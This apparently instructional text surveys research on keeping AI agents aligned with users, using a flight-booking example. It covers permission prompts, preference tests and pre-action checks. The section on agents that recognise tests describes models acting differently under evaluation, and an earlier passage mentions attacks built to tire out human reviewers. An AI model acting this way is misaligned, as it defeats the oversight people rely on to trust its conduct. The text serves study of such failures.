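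If the Lisbon user caught bad tickets at these rates, approval would save little. A perfect check of the non-refundable ticket saves €60 on average, but a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes saves about €8, and one who catches 5% saves €3.

The testers were judging technical commands, which may be harder to assess than a flight, and the company was arguing for an automated alternative to its own prompts. But smaller studies had similar results. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script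 would do.

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. Hyrax cites Anthropic data showing that users reject 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts. Part of the difference may be that a plan contains more to dislike than a routine command does.

Attackers could exploit inattention too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire out reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

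### Proposed remedies

Letting users set rules in advance can reduce prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. In the second, an AI model allowed eight actions automatically and passed the other ten to the user. The third group set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

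The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. The rules also gave less protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the task. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action and 46% in the group with the AI model. The model had flagged all seven unrequested actions, so the approvals in that group came from the users.

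Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everyone accepted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. More worryingly, participants in the group with rules approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. Yan cautions that this group saw only the actions their own rules had left open, so the experiment can't show why they approved more. The simulation also had no real consequences. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, although their protection differed.

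Users can also grant narrower permissions. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a system called ConLeash added limits to "Always Allow", such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Users granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, and each grant covered less. But these limits don't describe what the user wants. A permission to buy any flight under €150 would still cover the €90 night flight and a ticket for the wrong date.

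Many products match their approval prompts to the stakes of an action, as the developer does when deciding which actions need a check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. This approach depends on the system recognising which actions are serious. When Yan had a model classify 120 tools from their descriptions, it would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. The model didn't inspect individual calls, so it could not have distinguished a refundable ticket from a non-refundable one bought with the same tool.

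A model can also learn to predict what a user would permit. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports on a system that predicted people's decisions about sharing data with about 85% accuracy, and over 94% on the cases where its confidence was high. But about 90% of the participants shared information the task did not need in at least some scenarios. A system trained on such choices will learn people's habits along with their preferences. An agent may also apply permissions saved in memory to tasks the user never had in mind.

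Claude Code's auto mode instead uses a classifier to check whether each action is safe. In the tester study, it blocked 89% of the planted commands. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that, in a separate benchmark, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier did much better than the testers, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that it may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. It would probably classify buying a cheap flight as safe if the user had asked for one.

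Someone still has to look at the Lisbon payment with any of these methods, so a developer should find out how often users catch mistakes there. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what people detect, how long it takes them and whether they recover, because having an approval button shows very little by itself. In a simulation, the developer can occasionally replace the arrival airport, add a zero to the fare or move the flight by a week, then count how many users refuse. If most users approve a €1,400 ticket, the developer should redesign the approval request before relying on it.

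## Testing the agent on cases whose answers are known

An approval request covers only one purchase, and the user may read it carelessly. A tester can check the agent earlier, before it has the payment card, by giving it choices the user has already made and comparing its answers with the user's. The choices have to distinguish an agent that has understood the user from one that hasn't. If the user prefers daytime flights, a choice between an €85 daytime flight and a €90 night flight can't do this, because an agent that only compares prices would also pick the daytime flight.

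Suppose the user has decided that they would choose a €150 flight that allows a night's sleep over a €100 flight that doesn't, but not if the first flight cost €500. If the agent makes the same two choices, it values the night's sleep at between €50 and €400. The first choice rules out that it is simply looking for the lowest fare, and the second rules out that it would pay any amount for rest.

That range is still wide. This user values rest at €80. An agent that values it at €390 passes both cases, but might later pay €380 extra for a daytime flight and leave the user €300 worse off. If the tester instead offers daytime flights at €170 and €190 against a €100 night flight, an agent that buys only the €170 one must value rest at between €70 and €90. Its trades between fare and rest can then leave the user at most €10 worse off. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making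 in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the priorities given to language models with the ones their choices imply. It similarly cautions that close agreement at extreme priorities does not show that a test can distinguish nearby intermediate ones.

The narrower test works only if the user has firm answers at €70 and €90, and many users don't. If a user's answer changes with the wording of the question, neither flight is wrong, and the tester can count the agent as correct if it asks the user.

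### A driving test for agents

Brown and colleagues wanted the equivalent of a driving test, a short set of questions that a tester writes once and can use on any agent. They call an agent approximately aligned if, in every situation *s*,

*V*\*(*s*) − *V*^π(*s*) ≤ ε

*V*\*(*s*) is the most value the user could expect from that situation onwards, and *V*^π(*s*) is what they can expect if the agent follows its policy π. The user's reward function measures both. ε is the largest loss the tester will tolerate, and it is 0 for exact alignment. With ε = €10, an agent that does well in 99 situations but loses the user €200 in the hundredth is not aligned, because the condition applies to each situation separately.

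To prove exact alignment, the researchers use a region of possible weights called the aligned reward polytope. For every situation, the tester takes an action *a* that is best for the user and an action *b* that is not, and requires

**w** · (Φ(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*, *b*)) > 0

The condition is similar to the one for the consistent reward set, but it starts from the user's best actions and uses ">" instead of "≥". An agent that scores every flight zero fails because 0 is not greater than 0.

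Suppose daytime flights to Lisbon can cost €20, €70, €90 or €200 more than night flights. A user who values rest at €80 takes the daytime flight in the first two cases and the night flight in the others. An agent that gives weight *m* to each euro saved and weight *r* to rest makes the same choices if *r* > 20*m*, *r* > 70*m*, *r* < 90*m* and *r* < 200*m*. The second and third conditions together require *m* to be positive, so they imply the other two. The tester can therefore drop the €20 and €200 questions. In larger tests, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can identify the redundant questions. An agent that values rest at €75 also passes, as it should, because it would make the same four purchases as the user.

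Brown and colleagues prove that testing an agent on cases with known answers can work with any of four types of question. The proof assumes that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows, and that the agent acts on this reward without error.

| What the tester asks for | In the Lisbon booking | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | "How many euros is a rested arrival worth?" | One |
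| The reward of single states | "What score does a €140 daytime flight get?" | At most one per feature |
| Expected values | "What is this booking worth, counting everything that follows from it?" | For each feature, at most one plus the number of states an action could lead to |
| Comparisons | "The €150 daytime flight or the €100 night flight?" | Few, because random comparisons shrink the remaining region exponentially |

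Comparisons are the best way to test a language model. If the tester asks how much weight the user gives a preference, the agent will name a figure, but it may not follow that figure when it buys flights.

### How well the test worked

The researchers tried the method on an island gridworld, a map on which an agent moves one square at a time. The user's reward function gave 50 points for the goal, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water. Two comparisons were enough to verify any agent that met the assumptions. One tested whether the agent preferred reaching the goal to walking further, and the other whether it preferred walking on land to entering the water.

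Another experiment used a driving simulator with a synthetic user, a program that answered comparisons according to a hidden reward function. The best tests classified every simulated agent correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons the program had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

With real human answers, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set of agents the researchers had tried to balance between aligned and misaligned. This figure is uncertain because the researchers answered the comparisons themselves and labelled an agent as aligned if one drive looked reasonable to them. They call this labelling "unjustified", because an agent that drives well on one route may behave badly in situations that a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

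### Why watching purchases cannot prove alignment

If the tester can only watch what an agent does, no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment. Brown and colleagues show this with an agent that acts at random. Adding test cases makes such an agent less likely to pass by luck but can't rule it out. An agent that chooses between two flights by tossing a coin gets all five cases right in a five-case test one time in 32, and all ten in a ten-case test about one time in 1,000.

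Comparisons avoid this problem only because the proof assumes that every answer follows from one fixed reward function. A language model's output normally depends partly on chance, so its answer may favor the daytime flight today and the night flight tomorrow. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* also found that estimating a model's preferences and decision-making together predicted its further choices better than estimating its preferences alone. A correct comparison from a language model is therefore statistical evidence, much like a correct purchase.

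A tester who can only watch actions can still choose informative situations. One method the researchers tried selects "critical states", in which the best action is far better than the average one. It produced many redundant questions, and the number of questions grew with the size of the map even when the user's preferences stayed just as simple. For the Lisbon agent, this would be like testing ten versions of the wrong-date ticket and never testing the price of rest. Another method, which chose situations from the conditions that linear programming had kept, needed far fewer questions but sometimes passed a misaligned agent.

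Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments. The tester scales the user's rewards so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In every other state, the agent can stay or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. If a state scores 0.6 for the user, an aligned agent should stay when the gamble offers a 55% chance of the best state and take the gamble at 65%.

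The tester builds one environment where the odds in every state are slightly too poor to justify gambling, and another where they are slightly better than needed. If an agent always chooses to stay in the first and always gambles in the second, it must score every state almost as the user does. The scores can differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.05, as in the example.

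Each "question" in this theorem covers the agent's choice in every state of an environment, so two questions may involve thousands of choices. The theorem also makes strong assumptions. The tester must know the user's reward for every state and be able to build any environment, and the agent must follow a single reward function without error. In the Lisbon example, the tester would have to score every trip the user might have and make the agent choose between each one and a lottery over the best and worst trips.

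The dissertation *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) credits Brown and colleagues with formally introducing the verification problem but does not aim to propose new solutions. Testers of current agents have to rely on statistics.

### How many cases are enough

If an agent fails a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passes, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

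*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 119 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answers. The break-even chance of a misreading for the non-refundable ticket was 2.5%, so a developer who wants to remove the check would need about 119 passes and no failures, as the 2.5% row shows. A single failure in 60 cases raises the upper bound from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

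An agent that fails 4.9% of the time will pass 60 cases in a row one time in 20. If a developer tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions, all with that failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should run the chosen version on fresh cases before relying on the result. The developer should also use fresh cases after fixing a failure, since the fix may work only for the cases that revealed it.

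The bound also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the bookings the agent will handle, and that they are independent. Suppose 10% of real bookings involve a conference that has moved, and the agent gets all of them wrong. If none of the 60 test cases involves a moved conference, the agent can pass every one and still fail a tenth of its real bookings. Sixty rewordings of one booking are not independent, because a single misreading would affect them all, so they are closer to one case than to 60.

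Cases that a tester designs to expose misreadings are usually harder than ordinary bookings, so the agent may fail on them much more often than in daily use. A developer needs these cases to discover what the agent gets wrong, but also needs a separate random sample of real requests to estimate how often it fails.

### Building the cases

The tester can start from a list of likely misreadings and write cases in which each leads to the wrong action.

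| Kind of case | In the Lisbon booking | Right action | Misreading it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | The daytime flight costs €70 more, then €90 more | Daytime, then night | The wrong price on rest |
| Changed circumstances | The conference moves online | Buy nothing | "Get the user to Lisbon" as the goal |
| Conflict between two wishes | The only daytime flight lands after the user's talk | Night, if the user has settled this | Rest matters more than giving the talk |
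| Same case reworded | "Find me something cheap to Lisbon", with the flights in another order | The same flight as before | A reaction to one word or position |

A near miss is a version of a test case with one fact changed so that the right action changes too. The tester should give credit only if the agent handles both versions correctly, as in the paired tasks of Liu and colleagues.

Test cases need rewording because agents react to details that should make no difference. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) concludes from experiments on shopping agents that superficial cues can easily sway their choices. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), small language models chose between risky options. Adding the expected payoffs, which could already be calculated from the information given, changed 82.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's choices under one personality and 50% under a contrasting one.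 *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can be coherent about the economic content of a choice and still respond to irrelevant features. An agent may therefore pass every near miss and still fail when the night flight moves to the top of the list. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested for such effects by running 1,000 experiments in each product category with the products in random positions. A tester can do the same with a handful of flights, counting all versions of a case as one in the statistics.

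Some comparisons make poor test questions. Brown and colleagues point out that people asked about their preferences often compare two bad options, neither of which an agent that makes good choices would pick. It hardly matters whether the Lisbon agent prefers a €900 night flight to a ticket for the wrong week. When the researchers generated many extra questions of this sort, the test became so strict that almost no agent passed. They also removed comparisons in which the user would lose less than ε by getting the worse option. With a €10 tolerance, the tester would drop a case in which the daytime flight costs €75 more, because the user would lose only €5 by taking the night flight.

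The known answers have to come from the user whose preferences the agent is meant to understand. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared individual users' rankings of language models with rankings based on everyone's votes. The average correlation was only 0.04 by one method and 0.43 by another. Although the size of the difference depends on the method, an answer key based on the average user would probably be wrong for many people.

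The agent also must not have seen the answers. If its memory records that the user chose a €150 daytime flight over a €100 night flight, repeating that choice shows only that it can look up the record. To avoid this, the tester can change the fares and the city while keeping the same trade-off.

### Whether a model can supply the answers

Settling 119 cases takes a lot of the user's time, so a developer may want a model to predict the user's answers instead. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well this works.

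In the experiment, 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then made 13 similar choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. Real money depended on the results.

| What Claude knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
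| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two earlier choices predicted as well as the written instructions, as long as the choices were not easy ones. On the hard questions, predictions from the 13 choices were 69% accurate. People were not reliably better than guessing at picking the method that suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate agent.

Testers cannot use a predicted answer key that is wrong a quarter of the time to establish whether an agent fails 2.5% of the time. As the top row shows, a model can get 65% of answers right without knowing anything about the person. If the Lisbon test contains only cases in which most travellers would agree, an agent can pass it on general knowledge, so the most informative cases are those in which this user differs from other people.

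Lotteries are a narrow kind of choice, but research on tasks closer to an agent's ordinary work has found similar results. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 computer scientists who used an agent to write research reports. The agent proposed actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the users selected those they wanted. GPT-5 then predicted their selections. Random guessing had an F1 score of 0.50. GPT-5 scored 0.61 when given examples from all the users, 0.68 when given the individual user's history, and only 0.60 when given rules that users had written about their own preferences.

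Five months later, 18 of the users chose again for some of the same requests. Their new selections predicted their old ones with a score of 0.67, about the same as GPT-5's 0.66 on those requests. Individual users' scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.95. Some users' goals had changed. For example, one had wanted basic definitions for an audience, but no longer wanted them when reading the report alone. The answers to a Lisbon test can go out of date in the same way, so the tester should ask the user some of the questions again and discard cases whose answers have changed.

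"Digital twins", models that imitate a particular person, have similar limits. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins predicted 71.7% of further answers, while people matched their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that twins often stayed close to the population average, which keeps the average error low even if predictions for unusual people are poor. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that the usual benchmarks do not show how much human measurement a twin can replace.

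Accuracy also falls when the prediction has to be exact. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), a study of only 15 shoppers, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted a shopper's exact next action 25.7% of the time. A developer can use predictions to suggest cases where the user might disagree with most travellers, but the user still has to decide the correct answers.

### Agents that recognise a test

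An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. An invented airline, round fares and an inbox with only three emails might reveal that a booking task is simulated. The agent might then be unusually careful, or careless because no real money is at stake.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model which were tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest, so current agents may do better.

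These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or acts on it. They also depend on the method. About 11% of the variation in the ratings came from which model had produced the real records, and using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The researchers assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

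Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several studies, including one in which Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness of being tested. Safety-related behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the shift varied by model. In another, Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on the answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another group found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. One outside evaluator has already declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

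Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if an agent can respond to any signal that a test is under way, good behaviour in a finite test cannot distinguish an aligned agent from one that behaves well only in tests. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. The demonstration shows that such an agent can exist, but doesn't show that such agents are common. Behavioural tests can still reveal failures, but the result weakens the two-question theorem in practice, because an agent that treats tests differently does not follow the same reward function in the test as in use.

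Santos-Grueiro distinguishes agents that change their behaviour strategically from those that perform badly in situations unlike the test. The second problem seems more likely when booking a flight, because the agent has no obvious reason to hide a preference for night flights. It may do well in a test with three tidy emails but badly when there are 4,000.

More realistic cases help against both. Li and colleagues asked the models questions that make a useful checklist, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone and whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good answer looked like. A tester can base cases on the user's past requests, keeping the typing errors and unrelated emails, and use real fares. The tester can also run each case with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. If the agent buys different flights in the two versions, its results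 on the obvious version are a poor guide to what it will do in use.

In the test closest to real use, the agent handles genuine requests, and its purchases wait in the payment system for approval, as they would anyway. The user picks a flight before seeing the agent's choice, to avoid being influenced by it, and the developer counts the disagreements. A single user who takes one trip a month would need almost ten years to provide 119 bookings, so the developer has to pool bookings from many users. The resulting bound describes the agent's average performance across those users, which may be much better than its performance for this user.

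## Checking the facts a proposed action depends on

An agent can pass every test of whether it understands the user's preferences and still buy a useless ticket. Suppose the Lisbon agent correctly chooses a €140 daytime flight and prepares to book it for 11 May, the day before the conference according to the calendar. But the organisers have moved the conference to 19 May. The user hasn't read their email and doesn't know about the change, so the agent has to check the date itself.

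### Looking before acting

Every action takes some things for granted. *StateMirror* (2026), which studies coding agents, defines a hallucinated tool call as one that assumes something false about the agent's current environment. If φ(*a*) is the set of things that action *a* assumes and *s* is the current state of the environment, the false assumptions are

*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*p* ∈ φ(*a*) : *p* is false in *s*}

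A single false assumption is enough to make a proposed action faulty. For example, buying a user a ticket to a conference for 11 May assumes that the conference starts on 12 May, that the user is still going, and that the passenger's name matches the passport.

To check such assumptions, a developer can make the agent hold back any action that changes something, list what must be true for the action to serve the user, and look up those facts with read-only actions. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the shopping and travel benchmark *AcCoRD*, presents a system that does this. The system pauses the main agent before each change, and a separate agent looks for missing facts and approves or rejects the action. Where possible, the system identifies changes by the type of web request, since GET requests normally only fetch information, while POST, PUT and DELETE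 requests change something. Otherwise, a language model classifies each tool once from its description.

Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, phone and shopping. In 11, the main cause was that the agent had not looked up a fact it needed. In 10, it had seen the fact but overlooked it. The sample is small and another model assigned the causes, but the distinction is useful because an agent that read the organisers' email 40 steps ago doesn't need another search. ACCORD's checker therefore also reviews what the agent has already seen.

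Looking things up too early can waste effort. On AppWorld's easier tasks, instructing GPT-5-mini to survey the apps at the start lowered its success rate slightly, from 63.7% to 61.9%. Instructing the model to inspect content instead of guessing raised the rate to 69.6%, and the full system reached 78.0%. On the harder tasks, the two instructions together raised success from 42.0% to 60.4%, and the checker added only another 2.2 percentage points. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit by editing the agent's instructions. Asking the model to criticise its own actions without looking anything up worsened results, partly because wrong assumptions led it to confidently reject actions.

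### Deciding which facts to look up

The agent can't check everything, and the facts worth checking depend on the action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent can send routine documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. A lookup, like a question to the user, is useful only if its result could change what the agent does.

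Sources can also be wrong, which limits what a lookup can justify. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the calendar date is wrong, and the agent can check it on a website that is right 90% of the time. If the website agrees with the calendar, the chance of a wrong date falls to 0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2%. If it disagrees, the chance rises to 50%. Suppose also that handing the booking back to the user costs €10 worth of trouble. The best course then depends on what a wrong ticket would cost:

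- Below €20, the agent should book even if the website disagrees, so the lookup is pointless.
- Between €20 and €820, the answer can decide whether to book, so the lookup is worthwhile if it is cheap enough. At €200, it reduces the expected loss from €10 to €3.80.
- Above €820, the agent should hand the booking back even if the website agrees, because a 1.2% risk is still too high. It needs a better source, such as the organisers themselves.

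Wang and colleagues built a system called AMV-Guard on this principle. They tested it in simulated tasks where facts in the agent's memory might have gone out of date. The guard let through no harmful actions in the 1,800 runs they counted, but the agent carried out an approved action in only 44% of those runs. They also excluded runs in which the agent had started with the wrong action or misread the user's intent. With those included, about 7% of runs ended in harm.

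This kind of system can't check a fact nobody has listed. When Wang and colleagues tested theirs on unfamiliar kinds of data, it listed 92% of the critical facts and allowed harmful actions in 15% of cases.

### Support for an action and evidence against it

Suppose the Lisbon agent lists the conference date and looks for confirmation. It finds 12 May in the calendar, on the registration receipt and in the hotel booking. All three date from before the organisers changed their plans, so their agreement is little evidence that the date still holds. The agent would do better to search for what it would expect to find if the date had changed, such as a later message from the organisers.

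*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) bases a method called BlackSwan on this. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's example that a single black swan can disprove the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

One of their test tasks resembles the Lisbon problem. A user asks an agent to disable the phone alarms for meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. The agent searches for "cancel meeting" and finds two cancellations. ACCORD's checker searched for "cancel", found the same two and let the agent finish. BlackSwan raised the possibility that someone had cancelled using different words, so it searched for phrases such as "postpone" and "cannot make" and found a third cancellation, titled "Skip this time?". The researchers chose this single run to illustrate the method,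 so it doesn't show how often the two approaches differ.

### Expect, suspect, test

BlackSwan checks every action that would change something, as follows:

1. **Expect.** The model writes down what this particular action should achieve, before looking at anything new.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways the action could be wrong. Each has to be something an observation could settle, and the model has to link it to a particular part of the action or the task.
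3. **Test.** It looks for evidence in what it has already seen and through new lookups. It then has to mark every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, where "deferred" means that no available evidence can settle it.

A single confirmed suspicion blocks the action, and the agent drafts another using the evidence. Dismissed and deferred suspicions don't block anything.

For the Lisbon ticket, the expectation might be, "Buying this ticket will get the user to Lisbon rested, the day before the conference." The prompt for the second step lists five kinds of suspicion.

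| Kind | Suspicion about the ticket | What the agent looks up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The calendar entry is for a different conference | The registration receipt | Dismissed |
| Incomplete set | The user also wants a return flight | The request and past messages, which don't say | Deferred |
| Wrong value | The passenger's name differs from the passport | The saved passport details | Dismissed |
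| Hidden state | The organisers have changed the date | All their messages since the calendar entry | Confirmed: now 19 May |
| The task's words | The user asked for the cheapest flight, and this one isn't | The user's earlier answer about paying for rest | Dismissed |

The confirmed suspicion blocks the purchase, and the agent searches for flights on 18 May instead.

The model has to list its concerns before gathering evidence because it might otherwise adjust them to fit what it finds. Oh and colleagues say that a model which raises and checks concerns at the same time tends to raise those it expects to resolve easily. After seeing 12 May on the receipt, for example, the Lisbon agent might replace "Has the date changed?" with "Does the receipt match the calendar?" Scientists register their hypotheses before collecting data for the same reason. A written list also lets the software require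 a verdict on every item.

### How well BlackSwan worked

Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan on AppWorld's 417 harder tasks, mainly with the model Qwen3.5-27B. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed all of the task's automatic tests. In the table, "thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers. Costs for all three methods are calculated at the same price.

| Method | Success, thinking on | Success, thinking off | Cost per task, thinking on |
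|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 58.4% | 48.0% | $0.05 |
| ACCORD | 69.8% (as first published) | 55.0% | $0.13 |
| BlackSwan | 84.7% | 81.5% | $0.45 |

The best earlier result, 69.8%, comes from Jiang and colleagues' own report. Their code was not public, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD to get the other figures in its row. With thinking on, their version succeeded on 63.5% of tasks with one worked example in its prompt and 71.9% with three. BlackSwan, with only one example, therefore leads the best version of ACCORD by about 13 points.

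The researchers also varied BlackSwan's design, with thinking off, to find out what produced the gain.

| What the model asks | Writes its list before testing | Forms concerns while testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What does this action need to be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for evidence against the action helped only when the model had written down its suspicions first. The bottom-right version, which does neither, still did far better than an agent without verification (72.6% against 48.0%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from checking at all, and from other parts of BlackSwan, such as making the agent read a tool's documentation before using it. Writing down suspicions and then looking for evidence against the action together account for the remaining 9 points.

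BlackSwan also beat both alternatives with three other models, while ACCORD did worse than no verification with two of them. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, BlackSwan raised the share of successful purchases from 38.1% to 50.8%, so the agent still bought the wrong product, or none, about half the time.

At the common price, BlackSwan cost 9.4 times as much as an agent without verification. The extra 40 cents per task is trivial compared with a €200 mistake, but a developer probably wouldn't want to pay it for thousands of small errands. Turning thinking off saves little, because most of the cost comes from the text the model rereads at each step.

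The most common remaining error was leaving out a required change. BlackSwan did this 16 times per 100 tasks, compared with 25 for ACCORD. These errors are hard to catch because there is no proposed action to check. If the user asked the Lisbon agent to book a flight and tell the organisers when it lands, checking the payment can't reveal that the agent will forget the message. BlackSwan therefore checks separately for unfinished work when the agent tries to end the task. This check missed most failures but raised few false alarms, as it flagged unfinished work in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded.

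BlackSwan is also set to allow up to three redrafts of a blocked action and then run the last draft, even if a suspicion about it remains. This lets a benchmark run continue, but a developer should change the setting before giving the agent access to a payment card. An agent about to buy a non-refundable ticket should stop and let the user decide.

### Tracing where each detail came from

Another check asks whether each detail of an action has a source. Provenance analysis, which database engineers use to trace how a result came about, does this for data. She and colleagues apply it to agents with a system called ProvenanceGuard, which runs three checks before any action that changes something:

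1. Does the chosen tool fit the step the agent says it is carrying out?
2. Can each value be derived from the user's words or from the output of an earlier tool? A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
3. Does the context leave only one justified action? The model answering this doesn't see the proposed action, which makes it less likely to rationalise the agent's choice.

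The researchers compared this system with simply asking a model whether an action was misaligned, averaging the results over 11 models. On tasks chosen because the agent lacked necessary information, the simpler method let through 44.3% of misaligned runs, while the system let through 2.1%. On more ordinary office tasks, the simpler method let through 32.4% and the system 18.7%. The system also interrupted 13.0% of the office runs that had gone well, compared with 31.2% for the simpler method. The system cost about one US cent per case.

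Tracing catches invented details. If the Lisbon agent makes up a passport number, or pays €1,400 for a €140 ticket, the value has no source. But tracing doesn't catch errors in the source itself. The wrong date, 12 May, passes because it comes from the calendar. A developer can prevent some of these errors by specifying which source counts for which fact, for example by accepting a conference date only from the organisers' latest message.

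She and her colleagues also exclude text that the agent is supposed to write, such as the body of an email, because it has no source to trace. Because the system checks each action against the agent's own plan, it can approve a well-supported step in a plan that was wrong from the start.

### Refusing actions that could go to the wrong place

Some mistakes happen after the agent has chosen correctly. Suppose it tells an airline's website to buy "the second flight in the list", and the list changes order before the click. The website sells the user a different flight and reports success. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls this a silent failure, as opposed to a clean failure, in which the action doesn't go through and the agent can try again.

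Althoubi tested two ways for agents to identify the text they want to change in a computer file. Edits that used line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of files when the file had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never silently changed the wrong place, as long as the software refused to act when the text was missing or appeared more than once. For the same reason, the Lisbon agent should identify its flight by number, date and departure time, and the payment system should refuse unless exactly one flight matches.

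Ordinary software can perform such checks without a language model. In a separate test on typed commands, the simplest checks caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one. Adding a check of each command's options raised the share caught to 95.8%, but 10% of valid commands were then rejected. These checks make sure that the agent's instruction is valid and has a single meaning. Althoubi states that they don't test whether the intended change is correct, so a properly identified ticket for 11 May would pass.

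### What a lookup cannot settle

An agent can look up the conference date, but not a preference the user has never expressed. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that BlackSwan can't resolve a request with several plausible meanings and may keep raising the same doubt about successive drafts. They suggest treating a recurring doubt as a sign that the agent should ask the user.

BlackSwan currently can also let the agent act despite such a doubt. Its instructions tell the model to defer any suspicion based only on a different reading of the request, and deferred suspicions don't block the action. Suppose the agent has never asked about rest and is about to buy the €90 night flight. It may suspect that the user would mind, find nothing to settle it, mark the suspicion as deferred and buy the ticket. A developer should separate deferred suspicions about the world from those about the user's wishes,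 and have the agent ask the user about the latter before it pays.

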